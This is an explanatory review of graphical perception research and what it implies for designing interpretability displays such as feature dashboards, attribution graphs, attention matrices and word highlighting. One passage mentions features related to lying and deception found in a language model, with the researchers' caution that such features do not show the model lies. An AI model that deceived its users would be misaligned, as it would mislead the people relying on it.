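# What Graphical Perception Research Implies for Designing Interpretability Interfaces

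## What do interpretability interfaces show, and what does graphical perception research measure?

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network gave a particular output, or what its internal parts do. Researchers usually display the results as shaded text, heatmaps, histograms, or diagrams of boxes joined by arrows. An interpretability interface is a display of this kind that a person uses to inspect a model. Graphical perception is the visual decoding of information encoded in a graph. The term also refers to the experimental study of how accurately people do this. Such research took shape in the 1980s and has dealt mostly with ordinary charts. It matters for interpretability because a person who misreads a display will misjudge the model, even if the method behind the display is sound.

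### Reading a feature dashboard

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic broke the internal state of a very small language model into 4,096 features. A feature is roughly a pattern in a network's internal numbers that stands for one concept. The researchers gave each feature a web page, now called a feature dashboard. A researcher might open the page for feature 3450 to decide what that feature represents.

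The page shows passages of text with an orange background behind each token on which the feature was active. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit of text a language model processes. The researcher has to tell shaded tokens from unshaded ones, and then work out what the shaded tokens in many passages have in common. In this example, nearly all of them are in Arabic script. Some tokens also have a coloured underline, so the reader must keep two colour codes apart on the same token. The underline is blue if deleting the feature makes the model worse at predicting that token, and red if deleting it makes the model better.

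The interface next shows a histogram of how often the feature was active at each strength. For this feature, Bricken and colleagues coloured the bars by how likely each token was to be Arabic script, and the reader compares the coloured segments. Arabic script makes up 98% of the tokens above an activation of 5, but only 25% where the feature is barely active. Two people can read the bars correctly and still disagree about whether the feature responds only to Arabic script, if one looks at the strong end and the other at the weak end. The bars don't show the base rate needed to reconcile these readings. Arabic script is only 0.13% of the training text, so even 25% is nearly 200 times what chance would give.

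Another histogram shows which output tokens the feature makes more likely. Most tokens are in a large hump at zero, with a much smaller hump far to the right. The researcher has to notice the small hump and find out that it consists of Arabic characters and the fragments that encode them.

Missing highlights are harder to spot. In the random examples, the feature was inactive on five occurrences of the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"). A different feature was active at exactly those places, but a reader can learn this only from a separate display that shows every feature active on a single passage.

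Dashboards of this design are still in use on Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability research that hosts them for many models. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* says that the dashboard page "can seem a little overwhelming at first". One dashboard covers a feature for the word "dashboard" that is active on 0.003% of tokens. It lists ten output tokens that the feature promotes and ten that it suppresses. The two lists look equally important, but the top promoted token scores 2.17 and the most suppressed one only −0.36. A reader who skips the numbers might think the suppression of "wine", which scores −0.32, is meaningful.

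### The quantities behind the displays

When a language model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers. These numbers, called activations, change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers treat as representing one concept. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Single neurons seldom correspond to single concepts. For example, one neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

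A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to get around this problem. It rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations for one token, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training penalizes reconstruction error and the use of many features at once, so fᵢ(x) is zero for almost every feature on any given token. A dashboard's highlights and its activation histogram both show fᵢ(x).

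A saliency map marks each word or pixel by its estimated importance to a model's output. LIME and SHAP estimate importance by altering parts of the input and recording how the output changes, while integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one. Rai and colleagues note that such methods give little or no insight into the computation between input and output.

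Attention patterns come from attention heads, the components of current language models that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, and the attention pattern is the full table of these weights. When the weight between two tokens is high, researchers say the head attends from the later token to the earlier one.

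A language model normally converts its activations into word scores, called logits, only after its last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers to show which words the model is closest to predicting at each one. The usual display is a grid, with tokens along one side, layers along the other and the top-scoring word in each cell.

An attribution graph shows features and their estimated influence on one another for a single output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version whose nodes are active features, the tokens of the prompt, candidate output words, and error terms for what the method failed to reconstruct. An edge's weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically cuts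 the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.

Finally, a two-dimensional feature map plots every feature in a dictionary as a point, with similar features close together. Bricken and colleagues drew one with their 4,096 features and 512 more from a smaller dictionary.

### Marks, channels and tasks

Visualization researchers describe a chart in terms of marks and channels. A mark is the thing drawn, such as a dot, a bar or a line. A channel is a visible property of the mark that represents a value, such as position, length, area or colour. In highlighted text, the mark is the background behind a token and the channel is the depth of its colour.

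A graphical perception experiment varies the channel and measures how well people perform some small task. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, for example, showed 105 people one mark at a time in an empty frame and asked them to type its value as a percentage or an angle. The score for each answer was

log₂(|P − S| + 1/8)

where P is the answer and S the true value, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The added 1/8 keeps the logarithm finite when the answer is exactly right. The same people also judged whether two marks differed, estimated one channel while ignoring another, and reported whether an outlier was present in a display that lasted a tenth of a second. The order of the channels from best to worst changed with the task.

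Tasks therefore need their own names. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (Quadri and Rosen, 2021) sorts four decades of experiments into eleven low-level tasks. Four of them cover much of what a dashboard reader does: reading one value, comparing two, finding an outlier, and summarizing many values. People mainly use an attribution graph to trace paths from node to node, which is not one of the eleven tasks.

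The table sets out the common displays in these terms.

| Display | Quantity shown | Channel that carries it | Reader's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted text | Importance of each token, or a feature's activation on it | Depth of background colour | Compare tokens; summarize what the shaded ones share |
| Image heatmap | Estimated importance of each pixel or region | Colour laid over the image | Find the strongest region and judge its extent |
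| Attention matrix | Weight from each token to itself and each earlier one | Colour of a cell; row and column identify the two tokens | Find outlying cells; notice stripes and diagonals |
| Logit lens grid | Top-scoring word at each layer, often with its probability | Printed text; colour of the cell | Read single cells; follow one token through the layers |
| Feature dashboard | Activation on examples, frequency of each strength, effect on output words | Background colour; bar length; list order and printed numbers | Summarize examples; compare bars; find outliers |
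| Attribution graph | Estimated influence of one feature on another | Connecting lines, often with width or colour for strength | Trace a path; compare edges |
| Two-dimensional feature map | Similarity between features | Distance between points | Find clusters and near neighbours |

Interactive tools complicate these entries. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) replaces the attention matrix with running text and colours each token by its maximum attention weight. Readers have to hover over a token to see where its strongest link goes. They no longer have to decode rows and columns, but they see only one token's links at a time and must remember the rest.

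In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) doubt that the vocabulary of channels can predict how well a display works. They argue that people rarely read single values from a chart. Someone looking at a scatterplot wants to see the shape of the whole cloud, which depends on the data and small drawing details as well as the channel. For instance, people find an O among Qs more slowly than a Q among Os, but bolding the letters makes the slower search much easier.

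The criticism is fairly strong for dashboards, since nobody reads one to learn the activation on a single token. It is weaker for attribution graphs, where readers do follow individual edges and compare their strengths. Highlighted text raises a difficulty that neither side of this dispute addresses. Unlike the visible pattern in a scatterplot, the pattern in a set of highlighted passages lies in what the words mean, so a person can see every shade correctly and still miss it. Perception results may also transfer poorly to these interfaces, as Quadri and Rosen found that most studies covered few encodings, tasks and datasets, and that few had been replicated.

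### Three ways a display can fail

A display can lead a reader to a false belief about a model because the interpretability method misrepresents the model, because the reader misreads the display, or because the reader infers too much from a correct reading. These problems have different remedies, so they need to be distinguished.

Attribution graphs can mislead because of the method used to produce them. They describe a replacement model, in which more interpretable components stand in for parts of the original. The largest replacement that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. For any one prompt they add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but this does not guarantee that the two models reach the output in the same way. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that graphs of addition show features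 that work like entries in a lookup table, while other research found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. Drawing the graph better would not reveal the helix. Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by changing features inside the original model and observing whether the effects match those the graph predicts.

Readers can misperceive what an interface displays. They can take a pale token for an unshaded one, follow the wrong line where two edges cross, or misjudge what share of a bar represents Arabic script. Perception research is directly relevant to these errors because its experiments compare what people report with values the experimenter knows.

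Readers can over-infer from a display even when they read it correctly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features related to lying and deception in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They warned against reading much into this, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying are different things. The choice of examples can also lead to over-inference. The strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all references to the bridge, but weaker ones included similar bridges and other monuments, so a reader who sees only the top examples will think the feature is narrower than it is. *Announcing Neuronpedia* cites how misleading such examples can be as a reason to let users test a feature on their own text.

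Perception experiments can measure whether people see patterns in random data, or whether they draw narrower conclusions when weak examples appear beside strong ones. But some errors would remain however the display was changed. One attention head that Luger and colleagues examined links the two tokens of a year, so that in 1776 it attends from "776" back to "1". The attention patterns suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. The researchers had to run the years one after another through a fixed prompt to discover that the strong attention stops at 1986.

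## How accurately do people read different visual encodings?

Most advice about which visual channel to use goes back to Cleveland and McGill's *Graphical Perception* (1984). They thought chart design relied too much on rules of thumb, so they proposed a theory of how people read numbers from graphs, ranked the visual channels by expected accuracy, and tested part of the ranking. Their tests used ordinary charts, so applying the ranking to an interpretability display is an extrapolation.

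### The ranking and the theory behind it

Cleveland and McGill began with what they called elementary perceptual tasks. Each is a judgement that a viewer makes to extract a number, such as comparing the heights of two dots on the same axis or judging the angle of a pie slice. One chart can call for several of them. People reading a bar chart probably judge where the tops of the bars fall on the scale, but the bars also differ in length and area. The theory has ten tasks in six ranks, from most to least accurate:

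1. Position along a common scale
2. Position along identical scales that are not aligned
3. Length, direction and angle
4. Area
5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and colour saturation

They left out hue because it has no natural order from small to large.

Cleveland and McGill studied accuracy on the premise that people who read individual values more accurately will also see patterns more easily. They conceded that a table is better than a graph if the only goal is to convey exact numbers. To support their premise, they redrew charts and pointed to patterns that became visible, but they didn't measure how well other people found those patterns.

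The order from length to area to volume came from psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to perceived ones. Under Stevens's power law, a perceived magnitude p depends on the actual magnitude a as

p = k aᵅ

where k is a constant and the exponent α depends on what people are judging. If α is 1, something twice as large looks twice as large. If α is 0.7, a circle with four times the area looks only 4^0.7 ≈ 2.6 times as large. Earlier experiments had generally put the exponent close to 1 for length, lower for area and lower still for volume. A designer could try to compensate by enlarging the circles. At an exponent of 0.7, a circle needs about 7.2 times the area to look four times as large. Cleveland and McGill advised against this, partly because the exponent varies from person to person.

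They used Weber's law to explain why people should read position on non-aligned scales more accurately than length. Under this law, the smallest difference people can reliably detect between two lengths is a fixed fraction of the length. Bars of 90 and 92 millimetres differ by about 2%, which is easy to miss. Inside identical frames 100 millimetres tall, the same bars leave gaps of 10 and 8 millimetres, which differ by 20%, so a reader can tell from the gaps which bar is longer.

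### The experiments on position, length and angle

The 1984 experiments covered only position, length and angle. In one, 55 people looked at bar charts in which dots marked two bars or two segments of stacked bars. They said which was smaller and then made "a quick visual judgment" of what percentage the smaller was of the larger. Ordinary bars share a baseline, so people could compare the positions of their tops, but the upper segments of stacked bars start at different heights, so people had to compare their lengths. In the other, 54 people judged the same sets of numbers as bar charts and as pie charts. Each experiment yielded 51 usable sets of answers. Cleveland and McGill detected no difference in accuracy between participants who worked in technical jobs and those with no technical background.

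They scored each answer as

log₂(|judged percentage − true percentage| + 1/8)

If the true percentage is 40, an answer of 48 is off by 8 points and scores log₂(8.125) ≈ 3.02. An answer of 41 scores log₂(1.125) ≈ 0.17, and an exact answer scores −3. Except for very small errors, a score one unit higher means roughly twice the error.

On this measure, people's errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large for lengths as for positions, and 1.96 times as large for angles as for positions. Large errors, of more than about 16 points, were 5.3 times as common with lengths as with positions, and 7.3 times as common with angles. Position judgements became less accurate the further apart the marks were.

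Cleveland and McGill tested area two years later in *An experiment in graphical perception*, where they asked 127 people to compare bare dots, lines, angles, circles and irregular blobs. People again judged position most accurately, followed by length, then angle and slope, and finally area. Distance between the marks harmed judgements of area the most. Neither paper reported a test of shading or colour saturation, the kind of channel that highlighted text and heatmaps use, so their place at the bottom of the ranking was still a hypothesis.

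In *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception* (2010), Heer and Bostock repeated the bar-chart experiment on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They added a pie chart and a bubble chart, and collected judgements from 50 people on each of 70 charts. Participants picked the wrong mark as the smaller one in only 14 of 3,481 responses. The five original kinds of judgement ranked in the same order of accuracy as in 1984, although people judged lengths more accurately than they had then. People judged pie slices and circles significantly less accurately than positions, and circles less accurately than pie slices.

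Heer and Bostock also tested rectangles, which people judged about as accurately as circles. People did worst when comparing two squares, although Heer and Bostock had expected elongated shapes to be harder. People may do worse with squares because they compare side lengths to judge area. A square with four times the area has sides only twice as long, so a reader who does this will badly underestimate the difference. Judging area this way would also produce a Stevens exponent of 0.5.

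### How much individual readers differ

These results are all averages. In *The Risks of Ranking*, Davis, Pu and colleagues (2022) collected enough data to look at individuals, with 109 people each making 1,200 judgements using ordinary bars, stacked bars, pies and bubbles. On average, people's errors were about 2 percentage points smaller with ordinary bars than with the other charts, which differed from one another by less than a point. Accuracy varied about as much between people, as the standard deviation of their average error was also around 2 points.

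The textbook ranking of these charts, from most to least accurately read, is bar, pie, stacked bar, bubble. Davis and colleagues estimated from their statistical model that only about 22% of people would have exactly this ranking, and they questioned whether designers should use rankings at all.

The textbook order fit only 22% of people, but it was the most common of the 24 possible orders of four charts. If all the orders were equally common, each would fit about 4% of people. Ordinary bars came first for 75–80% of people, and much of the variation was among pies, stacked bars and bubbles, whose averages barely differ. The data support a preference for bars but give little reason to rank the other three.

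Davis and colleagues make a stronger argument that researchers should drop the logarithm and report errors in percentage points, because designers have to weigh accuracy against space, appearance and other concerns. The 1984 result that angle errors were about twice as large as position errors sounds more decisive than a gap of 2 percentage points between pies and bars. That gap sounds minor, particularly as about 70% of the answers in the 2022 experiment were multiples of 5, but its importance depends on the decision. For someone asking which of two attribution scores is larger, it won't matter if one score is twice the other, but it could if they are nearly equal.

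### Reading from memory

In the experiments above, people compared marks they could see at the same time. Someone comparing two feature dashboards often has to remember one while looking at the other. McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, tested this kind of memory with 49 students. The students saw two, four or eight values for three quarters of a second, shown as bars, points on a line, misaligned bars, circles, tilted segments or grey squares. The screen then went blank for a quarter of a second, and the students redrew the values with a mouse in another part of the screen.

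The 1984 ranking did not hold even when students reproduced only two values. They reproduced bars fairly well and points on a line badly, although both use position. With circles, they made consistent errors. The number of values had roughly ten times as much influence as the choice of channel, and students did worse with eight values than with four on every channel. They also tended to redraw small values too large and large values too small.

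McColeman and colleagues derived new rankings from their data, but these are weak. With four values on display, a channel had only a 50% to 56% chance of producing a smaller error than the one ranked just below it. The method may also have favoured some channels. Dragging a mouse upward is a more natural way to raise a bar than to rotate a line, and students who always dragged up from zero may have stopped too early. The effect of memory load is more convincing, since it appeared in all six channels and is consistent with what psychologists know about visual memory. For a dashboard, it suggests that putting two features side by side will help more than changing how either one is drawn.

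### Reading a value and spotting an outlier

The clearest example of a channel's rank changing with the task comes from Lee and colleagues, who showed 105 people isolated marks. Area was one of the worst channels for reading a value and the best for detecting an outlier.

Each brief display in the outlier test contained 20 marks. When there was an outlier, it differed from the other marks by half the channel's full range. The table compares the two tasks. The reading errors are converted from each channel's average log score and shown as a percentage of the full range.

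| Channel | Typical error when reading one value | Correct answers about an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a point on a line | 9% | 89% |
| Tilt | 9% | 83% |
| Length | 11% | 80% |
| Curvature | 12% | 86% |
| Colour saturation | 15% | 79% |
| Area | 19% | 92% |
| Luminance (lightness) | 21% | 77% |
| Hue | Not tested | 90% |

People read area poorly mainly because they overestimate small squares. Lee and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.424, which means that people would typically read a square covering 25% of the available space as about 56%. Someone judging by side length would say 50%. Correcting for this curve reduced the average error for area almost to that for position. But the correction is for the average reader, so the 1984 objection about differences between people still applies.

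Area's success at outlier detection also has limits. Participants knew which channel to watch, and all the other marks were identical. A larger square also covers more of the screen, so participants may have noticed a change in brightness instead of size. In a display with marks of many sizes, a large one would probably stand out less.

Luminance came last on both tasks, which supports the low rank that Cleveland and McGill gave shading. Part of its disadvantage may come from the set-up. Participants could compare a line with the edge of the frame around it, but they saw the colour scale only before the block of trials began. They also used their own uncalibrated screens. A scale that stays visible beside the data might narrow the gap.

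People judged tilt much more accurately than older work on angles would suggest. Lee and colleagues suggest that angles seemed hard to judge because they were tested in pie charts, where slices also differ in area and arc length. This can't be the whole explanation, since the 1986 participants saw bare angles and still judged them less accurately than lengths. They had to estimate what percentage one angle was of another, while the 2026 participants judged the direction of a single line, with horizontal and vertical as natural landmarks.

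The log scores from the two periods are not comparable because Lee and colleagues used a 0-to-1 scale, on which the added 1/8 is worth 12.5 percentage points. This makes the scores for small errors much closer together. An 8-point error scores 2.85 units more than a 1-point error under the 1984 formula, but only 0.60 more under theirs.

Combining channels can reduce accuracy more than choosing a weak channel. When marks varied in area as well as tilt, people judged tilt about as inaccurately as if they were guessing at random. Varying a colour's lightness made its saturation harder to judge, but varying saturation had little effect on judgements of lightness. Varying colour also had little effect on judgements of length. The experiment collected only about 105 pairs of answers for each combination, so it could have missed small effects.

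### Do people read encodings or images?

Reda and colleagues think that more experiments of this kind will not help. An encoding is a set of rules for turning data into marks, but a viewer sees only the finished image. Their example is the icon array, which shows a proportion by colouring some of the icons in a grid. In one study that kept the encoding the same, the arrangement of the coloured icons accounted for most of the variation in how accurately people estimated the proportion. If results change this much with the data and layout, researchers would need to test an enormous number of combinations.

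Rainbow colour scales run through a series of hues as the value rises. Visualization researchers have warned against them for decades because people can't reliably tell which hue stands for a higher value. They usually recommend a perceptually uniform scale, such as pale to dark blue, on which equal steps in the data look like equal steps in colour. Reda and colleagues describe an experiment by Reda and Szafir in which people had to find the one map that differed among four colour-coded maps. People did best with a rainbow scale and worst with the uniform blue one. Reda later found that the rainbow was better when the odd map differed in its overall distribution of values, and a single-hue scale was better when it differed in a small local feature.

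Their explanation is that a rainbow colormap divides a smooth surface into bands of red, green and blue, whose shapes people can compare. The bands work rather like histogram bins, which also impose divisions that aren't in the data.

All the experiments that Reda and colleagues cite in favour of rainbows come from Reda's own earlier work, and they acknowledge that other researchers continue to find rainbows ineffective. They also agree that hue is poor for reading numerical values. The two sides partly measured different things. A rainbow can help people tell two whole maps apart and still mislead someone trying to read the value at one point. Its colour bands could also lead someone reading a heatmap of pixel importance to mistake the edge of a band for a sharp boundary in what the model responds to.

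Reda and colleagues propose testing encodings by feeding images of charts to a computer model of early vision instead of showing them to people. They tried this on scatterplots. The model detects edges in four orientations at several scales and reduces each image to about 1,000 statistics. A simple linear classifier then uses the difference between two scatterplots' statistics to predict which has the stronger correlation. The researchers trained the classifier on the true correlations, without human answers.

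The classifier was compared with people who had made the same choice between plots in an earlier experiment. When one plot had a correlation of 0.4, people needed a difference of about 0.1 to choose correctly 75% of the time. The classifier's threshold, the difference it needed to reach the same accuracy, was within or right next to the 95% confidence interval for people at all six starting correlations, from 0.3 to 0.8. Both thresholds got smaller as the correlation got stronger.

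The match is striking, but it covers one judgement on one type of chart, and the human result was already known. Reda and colleagues have yet to show that the method can tell an effective design from an ineffective one, or that it reproduces the unusual mistakes people make. Each new combination of chart and task requires training a new classifier. The model also leaves out attention and working memory, which McColeman and colleagues' results suggest are a large part of the problem when people compare displays.

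The top of the ranking holds despite their criticism, since people compared values more accurately from a common baseline in 1984, 2010 and 2022, on paper and online. The criticism is much stronger against the premise that reading single values accurately leads to better perception of patterns. The experiments with rainbow scales are direct evidence against that premise, because people found the odd map more easily with a channel that is bad for reading values.

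Long (2026), in *Computational Models of Visualization Perception*, also objects that a ranking doesn't predict how large an error to expect for a particular chart, dataset and task. Long proposes breaking chart reading into small operations and estimating the bias (how far people's answers lean in one direction on average) and variance (how much they scatter) of each. Long measured such operations on charts of probability distributions and combined them to predict how well people would estimate the mean of a scatterplot, without fitting anything to the scatterplot data. Long calls this an existence proof. It is evidence that results for one chart can help predict results for another, though a single success can't show that the method works in general.

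Long also modelled bar charts whose axis does not start at zero. Here too the effect depends on the task, because the shortened axis misleads readers who need the ratio between two values but not those who need the difference. If two bars stand for 50 and 60 and the axis starts at 40, the visible bars have heights of 10 and 20. The difference is still 10, but the second bar looks twice as tall as the first, when the true ratio is 1.2.

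### Choosing an encoding for a task

Printing the number is the safest way to show an exact value. The median error in the experiment by Davis and colleagues was about 5 percentage points, even though the participants were trying to be accurate and the charts were simple.

The ranking is most useful when people need to compare a few values, which should be shown as bars or dots on a common baseline, close together. For example, a feature dashboard could show its lists of promoted and suppressed words as bars drawn to one scale from a shared zero line. Readers would then see at a glance that the feature in the Neuronpedia example promotes its top word far more strongly than it suppresses any other. Similarly, when a histogram divides its bars into coloured segments, only the bottom segments share a baseline. Drawing each category as its own row of bars would let readers compare all of them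 by position. These changes may improve accuracy by only a few points, so they are worth making where they take little space.

When the values are in different panels, the panels need identical scales, and a frame around each bar can help. If the values are on different pages, the reader's memory becomes the main limit, so a designer should put them on one screen or reduce how many the reader has to remember.

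Size and hue are good choices for making an unusual item stand out, provided that the other items look alike. A designer who followed the ranking would have avoided area for this purpose, because the ranking measures how accurately people read values rather than how easily they spot an item. Neither result justifies using size to show how unusual the item is.

People may summarize many values better with a channel that ranks low. McColeman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people judged averages best from colour, and minimum, maximum and range best from position. For patterns spread across a whole display, the choice of colour scale should depend on whether readers are looking for a local detail or an overall difference. The scale needs testing on realistic data that includes examples of both.

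In a passage of text or an image, the words or pixels already occupy the positions, so a designer usually has to show importance with colour. The evidence suggests that readers will get only a rough value from a shade, so a visible colour scale and a way to see the number are more useful here than beside a row of bars.

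## Do people read highlighted words and heatmaps correctly?

The experiments on visual channels mostly used marks with no meaning of their own. But a highlighted word has a length, a meaning and neighbours, and a heatmap lies over a picture that the viewer recognizes. Researchers have run a few perception experiments on displays like these, mostly between 2019 and 2023, but they studied saliency maps, not feature dashboards. Saliency maps are still current. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a score for each token as the most common form of highlighting.

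### Rating one highlighted word

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people on Mechanical Turk sentences from online reviews, with a red background behind each word. A deeper red meant the word had more influence on an AI model judging the sentence's sentiment. Each person saw 150 sentences and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one randomly chosen word in each sentence was to the model.

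The researchers assigned the shades at random rather than taking them from a real model, so a full stop could be dark red while "horrible" was nearly white. This let them separate the effect of the shade from the effect of the word. They used a fixed-width font, so the coloured area was proportional to the number of characters.

No rating was right or wrong, since nothing determines which shade deserves a 5. Instead, Schuff and colleagues tested whether anything other than the shade affected the ratings. They fitted a statistical model of roughly this form:

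perceived importance = f₁(shade) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + participant + sentence

Each f is a curve estimated from the ratings. The last two terms account for people who tend to give high ratings and sentences that tend to receive them. If people responded only to the shade, every curve except f₁ would be flat.

The shade had by far the largest effect, so people understood the display in broad terms, but five other factors affected the ratings. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. They were lower in longer sentences and rose gradually as participants worked through the 150 sentences. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than fairly neutral words of the same shade. Ratings also depended on how a word's shade ranked within its sentence, so a word would seem less important if the words around it were darker.

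The participants' comments help explain some of this. One person gave "Best" a 2 because other words in the sentence were a deeper red. They were using those words as a colour scale, so a fixed scale beside the text might have helped. Another person gave a red full stop only a 3 because they were unsure why a full stop would matter. They saw the red but didn't trust it, and changing the colour wouldn't fix that.

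Schuff and colleagues ran two more studies to see whether the results held under other conditions. In one, 25 German speakers rated words in German sentences, supposedly from a fact-checking system, again with random shades. In the other, 60 new participants rated English reviews shaded with real integrated-gradients scores.

### Wikipedia sentences and neighbouring words

Many of the same researchers repeated the experiment with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking system. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random shades and 36 who saw shades based on SHAP scores. Word length, display order, capitalization and grammatical role affected the ratings in both groups.

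The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect with ordinary highlighting. It leaves out the SHAP group.

| Factor | English reviews, random scores | German sentences, random scores | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Display order | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
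| Rank of the shade in its sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No | Not reported |
| Capitalization | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes | No |

Only word length mattered every time. The effects that appeared once could be due to chance, given how many factors the researchers tested, or specific to one language or task. German, for example, capitalizes all nouns, which gives capitalization more opportunity to have an effect.

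The Wikipedia experiment added a test of whether the shade of one word affects how important the next word looks, such as whether a dark "New" makes "York" seem more important in "New York". Jacovi and colleagues classed two adjacent words as a chunk if they formed a grammatical unit and appeared together unusually often.

With random shades, people rated a moderately shaded word as more important if the word to its left was darker and in the same chunk, an effect psychologists call assimilation. A darker neighbour outside the chunk made the word seem less important, which is called contrast. When the shades showed SHAP scores, the right-hand neighbour within the chunk produced both effects, with assimilation for pale words and contrast for moderately shaded ones.

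Neighbouring words probably do affect how people read highlights, but designers can't predict from the evidence which way the error will go. Two of the three significant neighbour effects with random shades were close to the usual 5% threshold, with p-values of 0.038 and 0.049. Jacovi and colleagues call the study a proof of existence. They suggest the results differed with SHAP because the scores of adjacent words depend on one another.

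A designer could avoid the problem by scoring and shading whole phrases. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes explanations of this type, which link spans of several words instead of single tokens. Shading "New York" as one block would stop "New" from affecting how people read "York", but it would hide any real difference between the two words' scores.

### Correcting the colours or replacing them with bars

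Each of the 60 people who saw integrated-gradients scores rated 50 sentences with ordinary highlights, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars.

To correct the colours, Schuff and colleagues used the curves from their first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate. They then lightened or darkened the backgrounds of those words in small steps to reduce the predicted error. In the bar version, each word had a bar instead of a coloured background. Every word had the same amount of space for its bar, with the bottom of the space standing for 0 and the top for 1.

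The bars almost completely removed the effect of word length, which is also good evidence that the effect is visual. If people had rated longer words higher because they expected them to matter more, they would have done the same with the bars.

The corrected colours were less successful. They replaced the word-length bias with a different one that was just as distorting. Schuff and colleagues report that the correction removed the drift in ratings over time, but ordinary highlights produced no significant drift in this study, so there was little to remove. Corrected colours can also give two words with equal scores different shades, which would confuse anyone who also saw the numbers.

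Neither alternative dealt with most of the other factors. People shown bars still judged each word relative to the rest of the sentence, although Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars' fixed top and bottom to prevent this.

### The same sentence as highlights and as bars

Suppose a model classifies the sentence "The food was bad and the delay unacceptable" as negative, and an attribution method gives "bad" and "unacceptable" equal scores of 0.6. With highlighting, both words have the same shade of red. But "unacceptable" has 12 letters and "bad" has three, so in a fixed-width font the longer word gets four times the coloured area. A reader who is influenced by the total amount of red will think it mattered more. If the words are listed with bars on a common baseline, their equal scores look equal:

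```
The                      0.0
food          ██         0.2
was           █          0.1
bad           ██████     0.6
and                      0.0
the                      0.0
delay         ███        0.3
unacceptable  ██████     0.6
```

This example uses made-up scores and hasn't been tested. The experiments don't imply that "unacceptable" would look four times as important. In the English study, ratings peaked at around eight characters, so a 12-letter word might gain less than an eight-letter one.

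The bars let the reader compare positions along a common scale instead of shades. The reader can easily see that "bad" scored twice as much as "delay", and there is room to print the numbers. However, the list is much harder to read as a sentence. It splits phrases such as "not bad" across two lines, so a reader might miss that the words belong together. It also takes a line for every token, so a page of long passages would become unmanageable.

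Small bars above or below the words would keep the sentence intact, but bars on different lines of text would no longer share a baseline. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) included a similar design in a study of five medical experts, who each classified 200 research articles by study type. The interface showed each word's attention weight with a shaded background, text brightness or a horizontal bar underneath.

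The experts found the bars least helpful. For systematic reviews, they rated bars 1.75 out of 5 on average and shaded backgrounds 2.58. They also reported the most effort and frustration with bars. This is weak evidence against bars, since it comes from five people's opinions, not a test of how accurately they read the weights. The experts didn't find any of the highlighting very helpful, so attention weights may have been of little use to them. But the result suggests that a more accurate visual channel can make text more tiring to read.

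Changing the type itself can be worse. *An empirical user-study of text-based nonverbal annotation systems for human-human conversations* (2021) reports that making important words larger and darker disrupted reading, partly because some people associated large type with a loud voice.

A reasonable compromise is to keep light highlighting in the text, to show where the important words are, and list the few highest-scoring ones beside it as bars, so readers can compare them. This would also suit the participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), most of whom disliked word highlighting in a tool for identifying fake reviews. They wanted fewer highlights, with notes explaining why those words mattered. Another option is to put a small coloured square of fixed size under each token, which would keep the text intact and give long and short words the same amount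 of colour. Both designs would need testing.

### Maps laid over images

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether saliency maps matched objects in photographs. The maps came from Grad-CAM, which roughly maps the regions that influenced an image classifier. Thirty people saw binary masks, which show only the parts of the image above an importance cut-off. Another thirty saw contours, which join points of equal importance, and the other thirty saw heatmaps.

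Each person completed 60 trials. In each trial they saw nine versions of one map, made with different cut-offs or colour limits, and selected every version that captured the object faithfully. The researchers measured the true overlap between map and object as

overlap = area covered by both / area covered by either

The overlap score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The calculation counted a pixel as part of the map if its value was above the midpoint of the map's range.

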